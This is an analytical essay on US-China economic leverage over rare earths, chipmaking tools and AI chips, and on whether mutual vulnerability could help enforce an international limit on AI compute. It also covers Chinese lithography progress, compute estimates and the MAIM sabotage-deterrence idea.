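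Beijing had good reasons to prefer licences to an outright ban. Gerard DiPippo of the consultancy Eurasia Group said on a Trivium China podcast that applicants must reveal what they need and where it goes, which shows Chinese officials how foreign supply chains work. Officials can also approve just enough to keep a factory running without letting it build up a stockpile, so that a later cut-off would hurt quickly. Licensing therefore gives China both the panopticon and chokepoint effects that Farrell and Newman described.

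The worst escalation began on 29 September, when the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to any subsidiary in which they owned at least half. The change could have affected tens of thousands of firms (Liu, 2025, *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure*). Ten days later China announced six sets of controls, covering more rare earths, battery materials, industrial diamonds and processing equipment.

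One of the six measures would have applied outside China. A German company, for example, would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Products made with Chinese rare-earth technology would also have needed permission, even if the ore came from elsewhere. The measure closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule.

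In the same announcement, the commerce ministry said it would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for logic chips of 14 nm or finer, for memory chips with 256 or more layers, for the machines that make and test them, and for AI research with potential military uses. Chips contain little or no rare earth, but the machines that make them need some. Motors with rare-earth magnets position the wafer under a lithography machine's lens, yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching tools, and cerium oxide polishes wafers flat. China supplied 94% of American yttrium imports in 2022, according to Phenomenal World's *Strategic Interdependence* (2024). Beijing could therefore have delayed the equipment that TSMC and its customers depend on, and the licence applications would have shown it who was buying what.

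We don't know how much damage the rule would have done, because China suspended it before its main foreign provisions took effect. Chipmakers use only small quantities of the restricted materials and would pay almost any price for them, so a modest stockpile or a few smuggled shipments might have kept production running for a while.

### The Busan truce

Trump threatened a further 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. After he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, China suspended its October controls until 10 November 2026. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period and cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). The April licensing rules stayed in force.

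Natalucci and Rebucci regard these events as confirming their predictions, because China matched each American step and both governments kept their suspended rules ready for use. They also examined companies' earnings calls, where American restrictions dominated discussion until late 2024. By the end of 2025, Chinese restrictions came up almost as often.

The theory's fit with events is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Natalucci and Rebucci published in August 2026, when they already knew what had happened, and compared their theory with only one alternative. Earnings calls show that companies were worried, but not that fear of retaliation restrained a government. The clearest support comes from October 2025, when China responded to a rule Washington had issued a month earlier and Washington then shelved it.

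Both sides kept up some pressure afterwards. In the first half of 2026, Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to 24 Kanal's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026). In June, after Washington added companies to its list of Chinese firms with military links, Beijing imposed export controls on ten American organisations. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* notes that they included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies trying to replace Chinese supply. The controls made it slower and more expensive for these companies to build a substitute, roughly as American tool controls do for Chinese chipmakers.

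### What happened when the terms came due

The first test after Natalucci and Rebucci published came on 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of the October controls was due to expire. China extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027 (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). American officials had been complaining that China was not delivering the minerals it had promised.

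A week later the United States announced its new licensing rule for foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's advanced chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. This was a serious loss for China. The Institute for Progress had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

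The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. China's foreign ministry said the new rule violated the two sides' understanding, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The suspension of China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, so China could easily have retaliated by letting it lapse. Instead, it extended that suspension too, until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A separate ban on supplying the American military remained in force.

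The episode counts partly against both conclusions. China did not let the ban return, so coercion does not always provoke retaliation in kind. But Washington still issued the rule, which shows that mutual exposure does not reliably make governments keep their bargains. China seems to have been more restrained this time. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to stop further controls and would lose it by cutting off rare earths.

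Perhaps the simplest explanation is that mutual vulnerability deters the largest cut-offs better than it deters moderate ones. Washington could reasonably guess that China would not give up the whole truce over rented chips. Natalucci and Rebucci themselves expect lower-level competition to continue, including pressure on third countries. This is a problem for using mutual vulnerability to enforce a compute limit, because a government could also exceed the limit in steps too small to justify an economic war.

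The truce still held in early December but was under more strain. Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it might double the rate if talks failed. On 30 November, China introduced controls on exports of advanced robots and their components to all countries, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

### Older chips and AI technology

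Rare earths are China's best-known source of leverage, but it has tried others. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three conditions for a true chokepoint: one country or a close coalition must supply nearly all of a good, buyers must have no short-term substitute, and the supplier must be able to inflict much more harm than it suffers. China made about three-quarters of the medical masks that Americans imported in early 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so masks were not a true chokepoint.

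The case of Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes cheap, simple chips for cars, suggests that a supplier can cause a crisis with much less than a monopoly. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, bought it in 2018. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company on national security grounds, and in October a court suspended its Chinese chief executive. That month China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Honda halted production of some cars, and other carmakers rushed to find alternatives. Beijing lifted the block after the Busan meeting, and the Dutch government gave up its control in November as a "show of goodwill" (The Independent, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*).

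Car companies could buy similar chips elsewhere, but not quickly enough, because they have to test each new part before using it. The two governments backed down within weeks, but the company remained split. Its Dutch headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, which no longer followed its instructions. The Chinese operation has since begun approving domestic wafer suppliers, and a Chinese court has frozen about $318 million of Nexperia's assets until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects an interim Dutch ruling against it and says the ruling has no force in China.

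This outcome supports the view that each cut-off reduces the interdependence that would discourage the next one. The truce ended the export ban, but it did not restore the mutual reliance between the company's European and Chinese halves.

On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on AI itself, covering 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reports that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until a final list takes effect.

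These controls do not create a chokepoint by Fishman's conditions, because American companies offer stronger models and the controls exempt much of what foreigners want from China. They matter more as a legal tool. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and a government that already licenses exports of AI technology would find it easier to enforce an agreed limit on those exports, though it could equally use the licences to bargain.

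### Speed, cost and time to replace

The two sides' main forms of leverage differ in how quickly they harm the target, how much they harm the country using them, and how long the target needs to find a replacement.

| | Rare earths withheld by China | AI chips withheld by the United States | Chipmaking tools withheld by the allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Weeks, once buyers' stocks run down | Months to years | Months if servicing stops, years if only sales stop |
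| Cost to the user | Very low | Low while other buyers are waiting | Higher, especially for ASML |
| Time to replace | 18 months to more than ten years, depending on the estimate | Depends on access to tools | Five to ten years for EUV |

Restricting rare earth exports costs China little compared with the damage it could do to the United States. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce American GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. The 2025 restrictions closed some factories but caused nowhere near that loss, so the estimate is better treated as a warning about a long shortage than as the cost of a short one. Even a tenth of the estimated loss would be many times the export revenue China gave up.

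Withholding AI chips works more slowly, mainly because the chips a country already has keep running. It costs the United States little now, because Nvidia has other customers for everything it can make. This could change in a slump, since China accounts for a third to a half of world demand for semiconductors of all kinds.

Replacing Chinese rare earths will probably take longer than American officials have promised. Bessent promised in October 2025 to do it within 18 to 24 months, and in November 2026 Trump said the country would have everything it needed in ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. Both deadlines fall in 2027. A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to start producing, and refining the ore and making magnets are harder than mining. The IEA expects that even in 2035, the magnet plants companies have announced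 outside China will meet well below 20% of demand outside China.

The Pentagon's recent behaviour also suggests a longer wait. New rules will tighten its ban on Chinese minerals in weapons from 1 January 2027, but officials have privately told contractors that they will still grant waivers in urgent cases, according to Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles and engines without waivers. An industry association says that approving a new source of processed material can take up to two years, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*.

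Natalucci and Rebucci estimate that the United States needs at least five years to become meaningfully independent in processing rare earths, and that China needs five to ten to make its own EUV machines or leading chip-design software. If they are right, neither country will end its dependence for several years, and it is unclear which will do so first.

A Chinese rare-earth cut-off would mostly harm carmakers and defence firms, and would only indirectly affect the American companies that train frontier models. An American chip cut-off directly harms Chinese AI developers. If the United States broke a compute limit, China could therefore damage the American economy but would struggle to slow the AI project that broke the limit.

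### How long a threatened cut-off can deter cheating

A simple calculation shows why the time to replace matters so much. Suppose two countries agree to limit compute, and one considers a secret training run above the limit. Let G be what it would gain by cheating. If it cheats, the other country cuts off some essential good from the following year, which costs the cheater L a year until it has a substitute after T years. Governments usually care less about later losses, so the model multiplies each year's loss by a further discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. Cheating does not pay as long as

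$$G < L\left(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T\right)$$

If L = 10, δ = 0.9 and the cheater needs three years to find a substitute, the right-hand side is 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 24. If the cheater needs ten years, it is about 59. A government that expects to gain 40 by cheating would therefore break the agreement if substitution took three years but not if it took ten. These numbers are invented, but for any positive L and δ, a shorter T lowers the gain needed to make cheating worthwhile, so faster substitution weakens the agreement even before anyone breaks it.

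The condition has to hold for both countries. If the United States could replace rare earths in three years while China needed ten to replace foreign lithography, then at the same L, China would need a much larger gain than the United States to make breaking the limit worthwhile. Beijing might then refuse to sign, since Washington would have less reason to keep the limit.

The model also shows why denial and deterrence conflict. A country can only threaten to cut off goods that the target still receives. If Washington had already stopped sales of chips, tools, servicing and rented compute, L would be close to zero and China would have little more to lose by cheating. Fishman makes the same point about threatening economic punishment in a war: a country that wants to deter its rival should build up the rival's dependence and hold the cut-off in reserve, while one that wants to weaken its rival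 should cut off supplies now.

Several simplifications make the threat look stronger than it would be. In the model, the other side always detects cheating, and the harm starts the next year. If the chance of detection is only one half, the limit falls from 24 to about 12 for T = 3, and from 59 to about 29 for T = 10. If installed chips instead postponed the harm by two more years, the limits would fall to about 7 and 42. The cheater could also stockpile, or finish its substitute before cheating. And the injured country has to be willing to carry out the threat, which would bring retaliation against its own economy.

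The model also treats G as an ordinary gain, but a government that believed a secret project would give it lasting military superiority might accept any economic loss. On the other hand, the model leaves out non-trade reasons to comply, such as a country's fear of losing control of the AI it builds.

Most importantly, governments can change T, and both sides are trying to shorten their own. China's latest five-year plan aims to make its supply chains more resilient to American pressure, while Washington is financing mines and magnet plants and recruiting allies to do the same. Kelly and Hirson call this the core dilemma of the truce, because recognising the vulnerability gives each side a reason to remove it. If one side gets ahead, the other may be tempted to use its lever while it still works.

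Nuclear powers faced a similar problem with missile defences, which could have let one side attack without fearing retaliation. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Nobody has proposed a general ban on building rare-earth refineries or lithography machines, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to one. The nearest equivalent is the MIRI draft treaty, which would give Washington and Beijing a veto over new chipmaking equipment.

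### Taiwan

The supply chain's most dangerous point of failure is Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its plants and which China claims as its territory. A war or blockade could stop production there for American chip designers. It would also hurt China, whose companies rent or import Nvidia processors made in Taiwan and buy many ordinary chips from Taiwanese plants.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless see Taiwan mainly as a Western weakness. They argue that an invasion would damage AI development in the West much more than in China, because every year China has been spending the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, the large American subsidy programme for domestic chipmaking. They want Western governments to pay for fabs at home. Their argument seems right about the supply of new chips, but the advantage would not pass to China quickly, because the United States already holds far more AI computing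 power and China's own chip output is still very small.

Some people think this dependence protects the island as a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book. They argue that China would hesitate to attack factories whose products it needs, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend them. Sceptics reply that Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty and might accept a very high economic cost. The dispute is hard to settle from history, because American military power, the risk of failure and the potential damage to trade have all discouraged an invasion at the same time.

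Recent policy has probably weakened the shield on both sides. Export controls deny China TSMC's best chips, so it has less to lose if the plants stop working. TSMC's expansion in Arizona will gradually give the United States an alternative, though for now the site produces only a small fraction of Taiwan's output. A compute agreement that kept some Taiwanese chips flowing to China would give Beijing more of a stake in peace. The agreement would also depend on inspectors having access to plants in Taiwan, where the two powers are most likely to fight.

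### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a different kind of mutual threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state approached overwhelming AI superiority, they expect a rival would disable its project. The rival might first spy on the developers, then tamper with training runs, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, it might use missiles. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance.

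Mutual vulnerability through trade relies on the threat of withholding goods, which would harm a country's wider economy. Under MAIM, the threat is to attack the AI project itself, so the harm would come quickly and fall on the activity that provoked it. This threat would also remain once China learns to make its own chips, because a data centre full of Huawei processors is as easy to bomb as one full of Nvidia's.

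MAIM depends instead on being able to find and reach the target. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. This argument is persuasive for the largest sites, but less so for a project that needs few chips or spreads its work across many buildings. Saboteurs, like inspectors, would have more trouble as the compute needed for dangerous AI shrinks.

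The risks are also much greater, because a government that withholds magnets can later approve shipments again, whereas a missile strike on a data centre could start a war. States would have to judge when a rival's project had become intolerable, with no agreed threshold and probably poor intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and placing data centres far from cities.

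They do not want the standoff to last indefinitely. They think a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that a state wanting to avoid an attack would have reason to allow them. They doubt that governments would keep a treaty without some threat of force behind it. If they are right, the threat of sabotage might still deter violations of a compute limit after trade threats had weakened. But inspectors would have to distinguish ordinary data centres from dangerous ones well enough to prevent an attack on the wrong target.

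## How fast China is replacing foreign chipmaking tools

If China could make AI chips without foreign equipment, threatening to withhold that equipment would no longer deter Beijing, and inspectors would have a second supply chain to monitor. Chinese toolmakers are replacing some types of foreign equipment much faster than others. They already supply much of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs buy, but hardly any of the lithography machines needed for AI chips.

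Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Beijing had aimed for 30%. But a fab needs every kind of tool, and the average doesn't show the shortages that matter most.

| Equipment or material | Share from Chinese suppliers |
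|---|---|
| Etching and deposition tools | More than 40% |
| Measurement tools | 25% |
| Lithography machines | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for the main DUV processes | Below 1% |

The last figure comes from the AI Futures Project. It means a Chinese fab with a perfect domestic lithography machine would still depend on Japan for the chemicals.

### Etching, deposition and measurement

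Deposition tools add thin films of material to a wafer. Chinese fabs need many deposition and etching tools because they rely on multiple patterning. This demand has helped Naura, a Beijing toolmaker whose revenue rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Naura is now the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm with links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025.

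Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers. The rule guarantees customers for Chinese tools, so rising sales no longer show that the tools are good. In 2023, Chinese suppliers had between 9.6% and 15% of the home market and sold almost entirely to fabs making older kinds of chip, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. How far they have since moved into advanced production is unclear. In March 2026, the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC, with a co-founder of SMIC, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

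### Immersion lithography

China still imports nearly all of its immersion DUV machines. Brown and Khan of CTS count roughly 90 imported a year in 2024 and 2025, and Brown told ChinaTalk that these made up close to two-thirds of ASML's exports of such machines.

China now has a domestic source, but on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had started production and planned to build about five machines that year and roughly 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna, in a report carried by The Standard. Aishengna has taken in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with SiCarrier.

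If Aishengna meets both targets, its output for the two years will equal a little over three months of imports at the recent rate. This could change if production doubled every year after 2027, reaching 80 machines in 2029 and 160 in 2030, but nobody has announced such a plan and the company's suppliers are already struggling to keep up.

Nobody outside the project knows how well the machines work. Tom's Hardware notes that Aishengna has not publicly shown one or disclosed its throughput (wafers exposed per hour) or overlay (how precisely it aligns successive exposures). ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour and align exposures to within 2.5 nanometres. Overlay matters most for multiple patterning, so a machine that prints 28 nm chips well in a single pass might ruin most of the chips in a 7 nm process. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier prototype, which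 SMIC began testing in 2025, with a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

Reports also disagree about whether the machines have been delivered. The Information expected SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT to receive them later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published three days later, reported that the first five had already been delivered. In both accounts, the fabs are testing the machines and not yet using them to make chips in volume.

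Most of the parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and late deliveries from local suppliers have held back production in 2026, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. Japan could presumably restrict the parts it supplies. SMEE, which also builds its own machines, says its newest chipmaking models get more than 90% of their key components from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which components count as key, since a machine can't work without its lens even if every other part is made locally. SMEE's record is also poor. No fab has used the 28 nm immersion machine it announced in 2023, and its older 90 nm model has hardly sold.

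Forecasts for immersion DUV vary partly because they use different milestones. Analysts at the bank UBS compared Chinese patents with ASML's and expect China to manufacture immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese fabs will use domestic machines to make 7 nm chips commercially. It assumes that the 2025 Chinese prototype was about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. From 2007, it took eight years for ASML to ship a model capable of 7 nm production and eleven for TSMC to start selling 7 nm chips made with such machines. Applying the same intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second calculation, which starts from each industry's early work on DUV, gives 2032 to 2038.

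Both forecasts could be right, since a factory might make many machines by 2031 that are good enough only for simpler chips. The AI Futures Project's dates are also based on one company's experience. China has a latecomer's advantages, and it can also take imported machines apart. AI could help with the software and simulations, but the forecast does not quantify this, so its dates may be too late. But ASML improved its machines by working closely with the world's best chipmakers. Chinese fabs, by contrast, long avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's gave them more working chips.

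Sceptical forecasts of China's progress have held up well so far. In December 2019, CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage* judged that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. Seven of those years have passed, and Aishengna's 2027 target is the first serious challenge to the prediction.

### EUV prototypes

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the team included former ASML engineers and used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some bought at auction. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Beijing wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

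There have been no reports since then of a chip made with Chinese EUV equipment. In October 2026, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, exhibited an EUV light source made mostly from Chinese components. Its claimed output is 15 watts, and it is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

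ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts when its customers began commercial EUV production in 2018 and 2019. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a machine that exposes 125 wafers an hour at 250 watts would expose only about eight at the 15 watts Langdao claims. Even eight is probably too high, because Langdao seems to have measured its light where it is produced, before the mirrors absorb some of it. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that the company did not switch the source on at the fair. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, but ASML's production sources now deliver around 600.

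Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026 to develop an EUV light source that uses solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide lasers, according to iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Its founder says the prototype is already good enough to find defects in chips and develop light-sensitive chemicals. Both uses would help, because China lacks the industries that support EUV as well as the machine itself.

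Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. UBS agrees, and the AI Futures Project calculates that commercial use will begin between 2037 and 2044. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that US restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed laboratories need to show results to keep their funding.

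These dates are compatible with a first working chip in 2030. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but TSMC did not make 5 nm chips commercially with EUV until 2020. A single Chinese chip printed with EUV would be an important achievement and would probably alarm Washington, but China would still need foreign machines.

Huawei is also looking for ways to do without finer lithography. Its "Logic Folding" technique, already used in a phone processor launched in October 2026, packs circuits more densely and shortens signal paths. Huawei hopes that by 2031 this and related methods will give its chips the transistor density of a conventional 1.4 nm process. That is only a corporate target, but partial success would make foreign EUV machines less valuable to China even before it had copied one.

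### Memory and packaging

Chinese memory makers rely on the same imported lithography machines as SMIC. Brown thinks the NXT:1980i, the main model that ASML can still sell to China, is good enough to make HBM2E, a generation of high-bandwidth memory, and perhaps some of the next generation, HBM3. Nvidia's H200 uses HBM3E, which is newer than both. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* concludes that China can make neither processors nor memory at the quality and volume it needs.

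CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, has little trouble raising money. Its shares rose 470% on their first day of trading in Shanghai in July 2026. The company is also due to receive one of Aishengna's first machines, so a successful test there could help China make memory as well as processors.

China is closer to independence in packaging, where the wiring is much coarser than on a processor. Packaging is the only market where SMEE's lithography machines have sold well, and in 2025 the company moved that business into a separate firm, AMIES. China's packaging plants could therefore drop foreign lithography machines years before its processor and memory plants do. Counting memory components is likely to remain a useful way to monitor AI chips for longer than counting packaging.

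### What China's existing machines could make

Until domestic machines are available in large numbers, Chinese output depends largely on the immersion machines already in the country. Two Washington think tanks have published estimates of what those machines could do, which sound contradictory. CTS finds that they could not match American production of AI chips at any point through 2035. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute find that they could almost certainly print millions of advanced processor dies in 2026 alone.

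Brown and Khan estimate that China's output could reach at most about a tenth of America's, assuming that lithography is China's only constraint. To reach that ceiling, China would have to devote every immersion machine to AI chips and learn to make its own etching and deposition tools.

Fedasiuk and Torres start from a single year's purchases. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and they estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 of them. At 275 wafers an hour, one machine running without a break could make

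$$275 \times 24 \times 365 \approx 2.4 \text{ million exposures a year}$$

A 7 nm wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of these need two to four exposures each without EUV. That comes to roughly 100 exposures, so the 90 machines could in theory finish

$$\frac{90 \times 2.4 \text{ million}}{100} \approx 2.2 \text{ million wafers a year}$$

The total would be higher if older machines handled the simpler layers, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate "several million". No fab gets close to this maximum, because machines stop for maintenance and wait for other tools.

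They think China can meet Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies. Suppose a wafer has room for 80 large dies and only a fifth of them work, the low yield they cite for SMIC's 5 nm process. Huawei would then need 100,000 wafers, which would take about 10 million exposures. Four or five machines could make that many at their theoretical limit, or perhaps ten in ordinary use, and China has more than 300.

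If this rough arithmetic is right, the number of lithography machines does not limit Huawei today. Memory, other tools and the skill to run a difficult process are more likely limits, and Brown agrees that shortages of other equipment also hold China back. A ban on new lithography machines would therefore have its main effect later, once China had solved some of those problems.

The two findings are compatible because one is a count of dies in a single year and the other is a comparison with American output, which keeps growing. A 7 nm die also has less computing power than one from TSMC's newest lines. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves put current Chinese production at 1% to 2% of the American-led industry's capacity.

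If China produced a tenth as much as the United States, the American lead would still be comfortable enough for supporters of denial. But that output would be far too much for a treaty as strict as the MIRI draft, since even China's present output, if nobody monitored it, would be enough to break the treaty's limits many times over.

China also has to keep its old machines working. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026) estimates that about 350 advanced lithography machines are running in China and complains that neither Washington nor the press has asked what would happen to them if ASML stopped supplying parts and service. Chinese fabs have been preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. If they succeed, a servicing ban will do less damage than its supporters expect, and Chinese engineers will have learned more about how the machines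 work.

### How much compute each country has

Estimates of the two countries' existing compute are even further apart. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. ChinaTalk's estimate for October 2026 is more than 30 million H100-equivalents for the United States and about one million for China, or thirty to one.

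Much of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. CSIS counted chips regardless of their power, and noted that the gap in computing power was wider. As a hypothetical example, if the average American accelerator did as much work as an H100 and the average Chinese one did a quarter as much, CSIS's figures would become 14.3 million H100 equivalents against about 1.2 million, or twelve to one.

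ChinaTalk's figure for China also covers only chips designed there, so it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have imported or smuggled. Adding what they can rent in South-East Asia lowers the ratio to about fifteen to one. Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply a similar ratio between the five largest American owners and all Chinese companies. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, took ten to one as the worst case for the United States. Given these figures, a ratio between ten and fifteen to one seems most reasonable, though a large stock of smuggled chips would lower it.

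Annual output from Chinese fabs is a better guide to the pace of substitution than the American lead in compute, because most of that lead comes from buying chips made by TSMC. China is further behind in output than in compute.

### Did export controls speed substitution?

China's campaign to replace foreign tools began well before the current US export controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2015, a year after setting up its national chip fund (the "Big Fund"), China published a roadmap that called for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The United States began the current controls in April 2018, when it cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips, and greatly widened them in October 2022.

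| | Before 2018 | 2018 to 2021 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American controls | Limits on the most advanced tools | ZTE and Huawei cut off, EUV sales blocked, SMIC restricted | Controls on chips and tools for the whole country |
| Big Fund capital | About 139 billion yuan (2014) | About 204 billion yuan (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |
| Other state support | Roadmap with targets for each type of tool | $1.3 billion for Naura in 2021 alone | Half of the equipment for new capacity must be Chinese |

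The fund grew by 47% between its first and second phases and by 69% between the second and third. The third phase is worth about $48 billion and explicitly targets lithography, among other areas. The controls may have made Beijing try harder, but we would also expect this growth if the industry was expanding and the government had already decided to support it. Two increases are too few to tell these explanations apart. The totals also include money for chip factories and other businesses, so they do not show how much went to toolmakers.

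The comparison can rule out the idea that American controls created China's ambition, but not show how much they added to it, because nobody knows what Beijing would have spent without them.

In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen looked for an effect of export controls on research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers. Their spending had grown extremely fast since 2015, both before and after the controls, and the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. Allen suggests that the early controls made Chinese firms want domestic tools without stopping foreigners from helping to build them, whereas the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help. He accepts that the figures also fit other explanations, including that Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign tools and so had less money for domestic ones. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select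 Committee on the CCP, gives some support to the stockpiling explanation. It found that from 2022 to 2024 each foreign toolmaker it studied more than doubled the share of its revenue from Chinese state-owned companies. Allen's data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may be the largest new effort, because they do not publish such accounts.

The best evidence that the controls did matter comes from YMTC. In 2019 the company began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. It formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so it was reacting to what had happened to other companies. This fits the self-defeat argument exactly, but YMTC is only one company, and deciding to switch suppliers does not improve the new suppliers'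 tools.

A comparison of industries suggests the opposite. Allen notes that China came to dominate solar cells and electric vehicles without American controls to provoke it, partly because foreign companies such as Tesla trained its suppliers. He thinks a technology's difficulty predicts Chinese progress better than whether it is controlled. But governments tend to restrict the most difficult technologies, so slow progress in those fields is weak evidence that controls work.

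Comparing types of tools is a little more informative. American firms had to stop supplying many etching and deposition tools to advanced Chinese fabs, and Chinese firms have since taken more than 40% of those markets. The same fabs, or their affiliates, could still buy immersion lithography machines from ASML, and Chinese lithography firms struggled to find customers. This suggests that cutting off foreign tools creates demand for domestic ones. But lithography machines are also much harder to make, so China's progress on them would probably have lagged anyway.

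The controls probably persuaded Chinese chipmakers to adopt domestic tools sooner, especially where a usable one already existed. There is much less evidence that they sped up China's progress toward making its own lithography machines, and they may have slowed it by cutting off foreign parts and advice. Allen argues that no change in American policy would persuade Beijing to give up the effort. That seems right about the government, but Chinese companies have often preferred foreign tools when they could get them.

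### Selling or denying chips and tools

A government can allow or block sales of chips, and can decide separately whether to allow sales of the tools to make them. The four combinations should affect the number of chipmakers and the number of toolmakers differently, and keeping both numbers small would support a compute limit.

| | Sell tools | Deny tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell chips** | Toolmaking stays concentrated, but chipmaking spreads to China | Both stay concentrated longest, if China keeps buying chips |
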